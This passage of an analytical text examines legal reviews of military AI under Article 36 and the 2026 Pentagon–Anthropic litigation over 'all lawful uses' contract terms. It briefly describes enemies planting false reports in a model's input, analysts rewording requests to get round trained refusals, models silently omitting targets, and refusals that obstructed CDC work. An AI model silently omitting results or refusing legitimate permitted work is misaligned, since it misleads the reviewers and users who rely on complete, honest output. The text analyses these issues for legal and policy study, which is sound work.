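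The ICRC derives a similar duty from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, whose first article commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. That commitment also binds the United States and Israel. Buchan agrees that a state cannot honour it without checking a weapon before use, but considers the resulting duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it covers only the law of armed conflict and lets a state put off the check until just before fielding the weapon. Under this narrower duty, an army could sign a contract for a language model, connect the model to its intelligence databases and train its staff before any lawyer had looked at it.

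American policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol, so American weapons get them whether or not the Protocol applies. But the Pentagon can narrow its own policy without breaking a treaty, and the scope of that policy matters a good deal for AI.

### Five national procedures

Article 36 does not specify who should do the review or how. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine national procedures, based on governments' answers to a questionnaire. SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm. The table compares five of the nine procedures as they stood in 2017.

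| State | Who reviews | What starts a review | Force of the result | Who can read it | Methods of warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An authorised lawyer, usually in the service that wants the weapon | A planned purchase | The service may not buy the weapon until it meets the legal requirements | Classified; government lawyers often share reviews | No specific requirement |
| Britain | Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre | A new weapon, or a change of use | Formal written advice, which a second lawyer checks | Classified material limits publication | Yes |
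| Netherlands | A working group, then a commission | A request from one of the services | The defence minister decides, and the decision binds the armed forces | Officials who need to know | Seldom; one review by 2017 |
| Sweden | An independent delegation | A request from an agency, which must report its weapons projects | Advisory; the agency can appeal to the government | Anyone may request unclassified documents | Yes |
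| Germany | A steering group in the defence ministry | A new, significantly modified or newly adopted weapon | Binding unless overruled | Decided case by case | Yes |

The result of a weapons review can be binding without being independent. The Dutch minister's decision binds every soldier, but the Chief of Defence, whose services want the weapons, chairs the commission that advises the minister. Sweden's delegation is outside the government and reports to it every year, but it can only advise.

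The conditions reviewers attach to a weapon often matter more than whether they approve it. Dutch reviewers approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and the armed forces must follow them. American reviewers generally cannot impose conditions alone, but they can recommend training or suggest rules of engagement. Dutch, Swedish and British reviewers also consider human rights law where it applies, while American reviewers usually do not.

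Parts of the American entry are now out of date. It relies on a 2006 directive about the Pentagon's law of war programme, which the department has since reissued. The US Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memo of June 2026, cites the July 2020 version. The department also rewrote its separate policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before forces receive them. These approvals are in addition to the legal review. The deputy secretary may waive the senior officials' approval in cases of "urgent military need", and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon must now notify Congress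 when that happens.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another rewrite within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could put allied forces at risk as well as American ones. The allies have a direct interest because some of them consider American test results in their own reviews.

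### Israel, China and Russia

In a statement quoted by Buchan, Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that "applying legal reviews to new weapons is the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. It added that Article 36 does not bind Israel. The statement does not establish whether anyone reviewed Lavender before officers began using its ratings in Gaza in 2023.

China and Russia are parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 requires both to review new weapons. A delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons can affirm that duty without showing how its government carried out any review. SIPRI's compendium has no entry for China, Russia or Israel, and its nine entries are largely governments' descriptions of their own review procedures.

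Reviews are hard to verify anywhere. The UK Ministry of Defence (2016) wrote that they inherently deal with classified material, so openness "will always be bounded by important concerns of national security". Goussac and Liivoja add that states have no agreed way of verifying one another's military AI. A supplier will therefore usually have to take a customer's word that its lawyers have approved a system, whether the customer is British or Russian.

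### Weapon, means, method or none of these

Suppose a supplier sells the same language model to several armies. The model reads intelligence reports and drafts a ranked list of proposed targets, and an officer accepts or rejects each one.

Under the American definitions in the compendium, this model is probably not a weapon. The US Army counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it has "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and a list of targets does not directly injure anyone or damage anything. The US Navy includes components a weapon needs to operate, but a bomb can operate without the list. The 2023 directive on autonomy excludes systems that are not weapon systems. American forces could therefore start using the model without a weapons review, although a commander's legal adviser could still object to a particular target.

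Some members of Congress want to close this gap. In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the Pentagon had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

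Most parties to the Protocol must also consider a second category, the means of warfare. Buchan adopts a common definition, under which a means is equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Lavender and Gospel meet this definition because they help people find enemy fighters and buildings, even though people make the final decisions. The definition excludes programs that map terrain or help a pilot navigate.

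This distinction works for software with one job, but it is difficult to apply to a language model. The same copy might translate an intercepted call and, an hour later, propose targets. If the army bought it as a translation tool, the purchase may not have led to a review, and an analyst can use it for targeting by typing a different request, without buying or installing anything. Buchan says the duty to review surveillance software developed for the police begins once the state decides it would be useful in war. By analogy, the army should review the language model when it decides to use it for targeting, but that assumes somebody makes such a decision and tells the lawyers.

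States would also reach different conclusions about whether to review a language model, because they define weapons and means of warfare differently. Germany counts an object as a means of warfare if it "directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities", and it may review dual-use systems whose intended use clearly contributes to warfare. A model that proposes targets probably qualifies. Norway's rules are the clearest, because they require an assessment of systems that support operational planning, whether or not anyone calls them weapons. The Dutch commission reviews instruments intended to cause harm, and it is debatable whether that includes a list of proposed targets. Belgium includes "means" in its definition of a weapon, which covers things designed to put people or equipment out of action. The model might therefore not be reviewed there, even though Belgium is a party to the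 Protocol.

The way an army uses the model could be a method of warfare even if the software is not a means of warfare. Buchan uses "method" for structural choices, such as attacking with swarms of drones, and excludes the tactics of a particular unit. If a headquarters reorganised its work so that officers approved hundreds of the model's proposals a day, that would look like a structural choice. German reviewers could examine the plan or doctrine behind it. American policy does not specifically require such a review, though Pentagon lawyers advise on new methods where they think it appropriate.

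Goussac and Liivoja think it is a mistake to spend too long on these labels. They favour a functional approach, in which reviewers list what a system does and ask whether international law regulates any of it. This suits a language model well, because its target proposals would raise questions of distinction, its casualty estimates would bear on proportionality, and its searches of phone records might raise questions of privacy. But almost every program in a headquarters would then need at least a brief legal check, and most states do not appear to review even their weapons.

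The answer is simpler if the model controls a weapon. Israel's Iron Dome identifies incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and fires interceptors, and Buchan regards the whole chain as one weapon system. A language model that selected targets and sent them straight to a drone would likewise be part of a weapon, so American lawyers would have to review it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

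### Evidence from the supplier

German reviewers normally expect a complete technical description of a weapon or means of warfare, including its intended use, its actual effects, its reliability and the risks that remain when staff use it as intended. For a language model, the supplier holds much of this information. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can prevent governments from getting such data from industry. The Dutch commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a product is lawful, though it may ask the manufacturer to run tests that meet the commission's requirements.

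Test results have limits too. Buchan points out that developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a system that distinguishes fighters from civilians in every trial may have succeeded partly by luck. The training data may not resemble the battlefield. An enemy may also tamper with the system's input, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. An enemy could similarly plant a false report in a language model's input.

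Even a modest claim about reliability takes a lot of testing. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that the model proposes a civilian truck as a target less than once in every 1,000 cases. It would need to test the model on roughly 3,000 independent cases and find no such error, because a model that made the error exactly once per 1,000 cases on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The cases must also resemble the reports the army's analysts will use, since a perfect score on English summaries of desert convoys is weak evidence of how the model would handle intercepted calls in another language.

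Refusals need separate tests because an officer can strike a wrong target off a list but cannot see one that the model has left out. The reviewer would need to know which requests the supplier trained the model to decline, how often it declines them, and whether it does so openly or by giving a vaguer or shorter answer. The reviewer would also need to know the model's exact version and settings, since a filter or a customer's instructions can change the result.

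A reliable refusal might help a model pass review. Marco Sassòli, a law professor whom Buchan quotes, writes that a weapon may be lawful only with specific instructions or with "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". A trained refusal is the closest thing a language model has to a construction change, but it only makes a use less likely, and an analyst may get round it by rewording the request. A careful reviewer would count the refusal as a safeguard only if it held up in tests, and would otherwise rely on conditions on how staff use the model.

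Buchan suggests such conditions for Where's Daddy?, Israeli software that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. This tracking leads to strikes on houses, which creates a clear risk of excessive civilian deaths. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of that risk and require them to estimate civilian harm and consider precautions before each attack. Reviewers of a language model could likewise bar its use on reports in a language it handles badly.

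### Updates that change what a model refuses

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and governments differ in how they describe when a changed weapon needs another review. Germany reviews significant modifications, and Switzerland reviews those that alter a weapon's performance or intended use. Britain's broader wording covers any change in use or capability. The Pentagon requires a legal review when it plans to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and its 2023 directive also requires new senior approval if an autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets "substantially differ" from those already approved. The Congressional Research Service says that a change in how such a system operates, for example through machine learning, requires more testing.

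In Buchan's view, an existing system counts as new only after a material change. Software that defends an army's own network needs another review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone does not need one just because it is lighter. The table applies this test to a model that proposes targets.

| Change in the new version | Does it need a new review? |
|---|---|
| It gives the same answers faster | No |
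| It names individual fighters, which the old version refused to do | Yes, because it has a new function |
| It refuses to estimate how many civilians are in a building | Probably, because planners lose help with a precaution |
| It silently leaves out trucks carrying oil for sale | Arguable, because no attack becomes less lawful but the list is no longer complete |

A reviewer who looked only for new capabilities would miss the third case. A supplier might add that refusal believing it made the model safer. But if the army gave its approval assuming that officers would get a casualty estimate with each proposal, that assumption no longer holds.

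Buchan argues that states do not have to review AI continuously. Australia's 2024 guide, by contrast, extends legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan's position fits the word "new" better, and it spares lawyers from reviewing trivial changes. But someone has to determine whether a change is material, and that may not be obvious even to a language model's supplier. Training a model to refuse one kind of request can alter its answers to others. The army would therefore have to test every version, even if its lawyers reviewed only some of them.

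That would be a heavy load for existing institutions. A supplier that updated its model monthly would release 12 versions a year, while the Swedish delegation was completing two or three reviews a year in 2017. Goussac and Liivoja observe that buying military AI can be more like buying a service than goods, which fits badly with a single review before purchase. The army could keep using an approved version until it has run its test cases on the next one and sent any important differences to a lawyer. This works only if the army decides when an update takes effect. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look for further guidance in cyber weapons, which also change over time and have already made lawyers consider when to review them.

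A review can also go out of date without any change to the software. Buchan holds that a state must review again when its legal obligations change, and Norway's rules specifically provide for this when the country takes on new obligations. A state's obligations can also end, as Finland's treaty duty not to lay anti-personnel mines did in January 2026. If Finland's lawyers had approved a planning model in 2025 on condition that nobody used it to lay such mines, that condition would have remained in place after the duty ended.

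### Two allies and one model

Suppose the US Army and the German army both want to use the model to rank tanker trucks by how much losing them would hurt an armed group, including through lost oil revenue.

In the United States, the model might never undergo a weapons review. If it did, a lawyer would probably approve it. The ranking is compatible with the American view of war-sustaining objects, provided analysts still trace the money. The Department of Defense also generally defers targeting questions to the operation in which they arise.

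In Berlin, the steering group would probably treat the model as a means of warfare. If Germany follows the majority reading, trucks carrying oil for sale are civilian, and the model's normal use would put them on the list. The group could advise against buying the model, or require staff to remove those trucks before an officer saw the ranking. The second seems more likely, since the model would still have plenty of lawful uses. The two allies would then have the same software under different instructions.

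Their disagreement has two causes, and removing one would leave the other. If Congress brought planning software under the Pentagon's rules, American lawyers would examine the model but could still approve the ranking. If the United States instead adopted the majority reading of the law, the American army still might not have reviewed the model, though the German army would have.

Allies could also disagree about human control. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations, although the underlying law is much the same. Having one officer approve a batch of 50 proposals might satisfy one ally's policy but not another's.

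Suppose the supplier trains the model never to propose trucks carrying oil for sale. If the model refused reliably, this would help it pass a legal review in Berlin. It would make little difference to a legal review in Washington, because lawyers there check whether using a weapon would be unlawful, and leaving out targets that American law permits breaks no rule, even if the model leaves out half of them. The Pentagon's operational testers might notice the missing trucks, but only if they had a list of what the model should have found.

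Norway's rules come closest to addressing this. They require reviewers to survey, as far as possible, any problems that could arise because an ally has different legal obligations or interprets them differently. A Norwegian reviewer would have reason to ask whether a model shared with American forces ranks targets by how much revenue the enemy would lose. Similar rules in other states would reveal many of these differences before an operation began, but would not settle whose interpretation of the law the model should follow.

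### What allies could share

States would save money by sharing the work of testing. SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews* argued in 2015 that testing autonomous weapons takes so much expertise and money that states have a strong incentive to cooperate. Cooperation would help smaller armies most, since many of them could buy the same language model as the United States but couldn't test it properly.

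Governments have mostly discussed sharing their procedures. The British defence ministry described a forum at which fourteen states compared theirs, and France has proposed that states exchange information and define best practices. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, reported that several states at the Geneva talks hoped such exchanges would lead to common standards. Knowing how an ally conducts reviews helps a state judge how far to trust the results, but it doesn't provide information about a particular model.

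States differ on how far they rely on one another's weapons reviews and tests. The Netherlands may accept a foreign government's assessment if that government substantiates it or has a good record. New Zealand takes other states' reviews into account, and Belgium may rely on their test results. Britain conducts its own review even of equipment already in service with another country. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews likewise states that a buyer cannot simply rely on another state's evaluation. Even within the Pentagon, a service buying a weapon must get its own review if another service has already had the same weapon reviewed.

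Allies testing a language model could share the test cases and keep separate answer keys. Each case might describe a truck, its cargo, its destination and the people nearby. American and German lawyers would each mark which trucks their own law allows forces to attack, and both armies would run the model on the same 3,000 cases. They could then see whether a disputed answer came from a factual error or from a difference in law. Both would want the supplier to fix a model that mistook a diesel truck for a milk tanker, but they might disagree about whether anything needed fixing if it listed a truck carrying crude for export as a lawful target.

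One army's results would apply to another only if both used the same version of the model with similar settings. A Dutch test of the March version would be weak evidence about the June version, or about a Norwegian copy with different instructions. Realistic test cases might reveal how an army gathers intelligence, and an enemy who obtained them could learn which disguises fool the model. The armies would have to keep the cases from the supplier too, because if the supplier trained the next version on them, the model could score perfectly without getting any better at reading real reports.

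## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who decides what a lawful use is

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a supplier may forbid a military to use its model in ways the law allows. The lawsuits made emails, internal memos and contract terms public, so the dispute is unusually well documented.

### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still excluded "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The same exclusions had applied when the Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work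 and when, in July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

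Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger and as essential to national security.

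Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

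Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had written a memo calling Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The email suggests the department still saw the designations partly as a way to get the clause signed.

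### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
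| Who heard the case | Judge Lin in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin blocked the designation in March and struck it down on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

Lin found that the Pentagon had little evidence. Its entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, and the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models. Nobody rebutted the company's evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after the department installs it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Lin concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She also found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, in breach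 of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active war. Its final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority decided that section 4713 requires no bad motive and that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but noted that the company shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions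 forever.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but they conflict on free speech. In passages reproduced by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority points out that the department tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the contract talks failed. This is good evidence about why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military, and that order was part of Lin's case. Government lawyers later read the section 3252 designation much more narrowly, telling Lin it would not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to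 Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her reading explains why the word "maliciously" is in the list. The majority can answer that this law says "any person", while the older law says "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

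On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

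The exclusion remains in force for now. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon might not use Claude again, since Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June and had set 29 September as the date for removing the rest of Anthropic's software.

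### What the ruling means for trained refusals

The two exclusions in dispute were terms in a usage policy, not refusals trained into Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court nevertheless gave weight to limits that Anthropic does train into Claude, which it said had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

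In the best-documented case, from 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The episode is weak evidence that Claude would fail in a military operation, particularly since the Pentagon used a separate version. But it shows that refusals designed for the public can obstruct a government agency's legitimate work.

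The majority's reading could affect every supplier that sells one model to several armies. If a company trained its model to leave tankers carrying crude oil for export off target lists to satisfy German lawyers, a defense secretary could call this manipulation of the product, even if the company's motive was good. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but this court readily accepted such a finding. A supplier that wants to keep its American business is therefore safest if it does not train its model to refuse anything where the Pentagon might object to the refusal.

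Henderson's reading would leave a supplier more room to restrict its model, provided the supplier is open about doing so. Openly refusing to rank those tankers is an honest way to enforce a restriction, while silently shortening the list is closer to the deceptive conduct she thought the law was about. Her test would therefore encourage open refusals, which are also easier for military lawyers to review.

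### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that a president answers to voters for how the country uses force and Congress can change the law, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If a company can withhold a lawful use, it replaces the limits the political system has set with its own view of what armies should do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court put this in constitutional terms, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

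Commanders also need to know in advance what their software will do. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer filed a brief for the Pentagon, but the concern is reasonable. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked to approve operations. Still, an officer who needed an exception in the middle of the night would have depended on reaching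 an Anthropic executive by phone.

Justice Department lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That is a reason for caution with any large model, including those replacing Claude, so it does not justify treating Claude differently. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than the others.

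Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Anthropic did not believe Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where one mistake may kill people. A manufacturer that believes this has good reason not to sell its product for that use, even if the buyer accepts the risk. The buyer can find another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

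This works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a point about reliability. But it also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and a more capable model would make that problem worse. In making that second argument, the company was judging what the law ought to be, which the Pentagon says is up to elected officials.

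An argument from reliability also holds only until the technology is reliable enough. Amodei spoke of what "today's technology" can safely do, and the technology is improving quickly. The parties could have agreed that the exclusion would lapse once a new version passed specified tests on realistic cases. They would then have argued about error rates, which engineers can measure, and the Pentagon would not have had to accept an open-ended ban.

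The two positions conflict less than they appeared to in the public quarrel. A government can make the final decision on what is lawful, and a company can still decline to sell to it. Amodei had conceded the first point, and the government did not dispute that it could buy from someone else. They could not settle whether the government may punish a supplier for declining. This matters more when there are few suppliers. If the only three companies with good enough models all refused the same use, their refusal would restrict the army almost as much as a statute. But if the government can threaten each of them with exclusion, as Henderson feared, none of them can refuse any use.

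### What the other suppliers accepted

Only Anthropic rejected the clause. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Hegseth's January instruction applies to every AI contract, so the Pentagon's agreements with Google and Elon Musk's xAI should contain similar wording. Less is public about those two agreements than about OpenAI's. The OpenAI agreement shows how much else a contract can include alongside the clause.

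| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military and intelligence uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance of Americans | References to existing US law, with further wording added in March |
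| Supplier's technical control during use | None | Runs in the cloud behind classifiers that OpenAI controls |

The last row shows that, surprisingly, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept classifiers that can block a request during an operation, while Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded for fear of interference, had no way to do this. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he runs a rival company and made the remark hours after the Pentagon cut ties with it. If he was wrong and the classifiers work, OpenAI has more power to stop a military task than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon may find that acceptable because it agreed to the classifiers and because they are supposed to enforce limits already in the contract.

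Even less is public about what Britain, Israel, the Netherlands or Belgium have agreed with the same companies. An ally's lawyers therefore may not know whether a supplier has promised the US government something that affects the model both countries use. If a supplier relaxed a refusal trained into the model at the Pentagon's request and shipped the same version to everyone, the Dutch army would receive the change without having negotiated it.

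### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The Pentagon's use of Claude in military operations is well established. The appeals court's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), dates it to 2024. The model's role in any particular operation is much less clear.

The evidence on Venezuela comes from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during an active operation, and later said that an unnamed executive had made the comment to a software vendor. According to press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny, the vendor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of President Maduro on 3 January 2026. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted the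 raid's legality, Claude's ability to do the job or something else. Nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop the use of its technology, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The appeals court described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform. Yet Michael's memo called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. His remaining worry was that a company that asked questions might one day make its software stop working. This concerned the next version of Claude, since Anthropic couldn't access the installed one.

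The evidence that US forces used Claude in targeting decisions in the Iran war comes from press reports. The timing makes this plausible, because Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months after the ban, and the war was under way in March. But neither court made a finding about what Claude did in the war.

As reported, neither operation would have breached Anthropic's exclusions. Neither involved surveillance of Americans, and if officers used Claude to sort intelligence or propose targets and then decided for themselves, that was not autonomous warfare. Anthropic's terms therefore did not restrict the uses that have attracted the most criticism. They did not address whether seizing a foreign president was consistent with the UN Charter, or whether planners of the Iran operation had estimated civilian deaths properly.

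### Whether the exclusions rest on law

The law of armed conflict does not ban autonomous weapons as a class, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive allowed them once they had passed its reviews. A rule that excludes all lethal autonomous warfare is therefore stricter than either international law or American policy.

An army may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in the setting where it will operate. If Anthropic was right that Claude could not do this reliably, then letting Claude choose and attack targets in a populated area would have been unlawful as well as imprudent. A clause permitting only "lawful" uses would therefore have forbidden it too. The practical difference is who judges the model's reliability. Anthropic had already decided the matter in its terms for every setting, including an empty stretch of sea where a mistake might endanger nobody, whereas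 the Pentagon's clause would let the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers decide case by case.

The surveillance exclusion has less to do with the law on the use of force, because it concerns what a government does to its own people. Anthropic defended it partly by saying that the law was out of date. The exclusion depends on nationality. The same usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so it gave a Dutch citizen no protection. If the Dutch defence ministry signed a contract with identical wording, it would promise not to carry out mass surveillance of Americans but would make no promise about the Dutch.

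The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the exclusions would have had little effect on its operations in the short term, which makes it harder to see why they were an urgent danger. The department could reply that its plans might change and that it did not want to set a precedent of letting suppliers decide which uses to exclude.

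### If every ally signed the same words

The courts never had to decide what "lawful" means in the "all lawful uses" clause. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether legality should be the only limit, but both assumed that American law would apply. Other governments could agree to the same clause and permit different uses.

| Request to the model | Lawful for | Unlawful or doubtful for |
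|---|---|---|
| Rank tankers carrying crude for export as targets | The United States, if analysts can trace the money to military operations | States that follow the majority reading of "military objective" |
| Find a civilian bomb maker at home for a strike | The United States | States that share the ICRC's narrow view of direct participation |
| Choose where to lay anti-personnel mines | Estonia and Finland, and the United States within its interim policy | Germany, and possibly Britain |
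| Plan a reprisal against civilian property | Britain, in an extreme case and with approval from the top | Parties to Additional Protocol I that made no such reservation |
| Track a suspected drug boat so that a drone can sink it | The United States, on its government's account | Britain, according to press reports |

An "all lawful uses" clause has advantages over a trained refusal when states' laws differ. It requires each army to follow its own law without blocking anything that law allows. Its scope also changes with the law. When Finland left the Ottawa Convention, a Finnish contract with this clause would have begun to cover minefield planning without anyone retraining the model or editing the contract.

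OpenAI's agreement gives up some of that flexibility because, according to the company, it fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the United States, this protects the supplier from later changes in the law. If Finland had signed a contract with the same provision in December 2025, the ban on mines would have continued to apply under that contract after Finland left the treaty. A supplier will probably want a clause that follows changes in the law if it trusts the customer's legislature, and one that resists them if it doesn't.

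The bigger weakness of the bare clause is that it doesn't say who decides whether a use is lawful. If a supplier thinks a use is unlawful and the customer's lawyers disagree, the customer will normally carry on, because it has the model, the intelligence and often a classified legal opinion, as with the boat strikes. In practice, "all lawful uses" then means all uses that the customer's lawyers approve. This may be acceptable in a country where courts or an independent reviewer check those lawyers, but the clause allows the same thing in a country where nobody checks them.

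A contract for a multinational headquarters would need a longer clause. In Latvia, where Canada leads the NATO force, Canadian and Latvian officers might share one copy of a model. If the contract follows Latvian law, it would allow the Canadians to request a minefield plan, but they could still break Canada's treaty obligations by doing so. If it follows Canadian law, the Latvians lose a use that their parliament deliberately restored. The contract could instead apply the law of whichever officer makes the request. The model would then need a record of each user's nationality, and the headquarters would need a rule for cases where a Latvian officer sends the finished plan to a Canadian colleague to check.

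## What current models refuse when asked about war

An "all lawful uses" clause does little to help an officer if the model refuses the request. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how often models refuse questions about war, and how often their answers stay within the law when they do help. The teams tested public versions, and the versions on classified networks may behave differently. The newest flagship models in the main experiments, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. Their makers have since released stronger models, so the exact percentages are out of date.

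### Requests for plain war crimes

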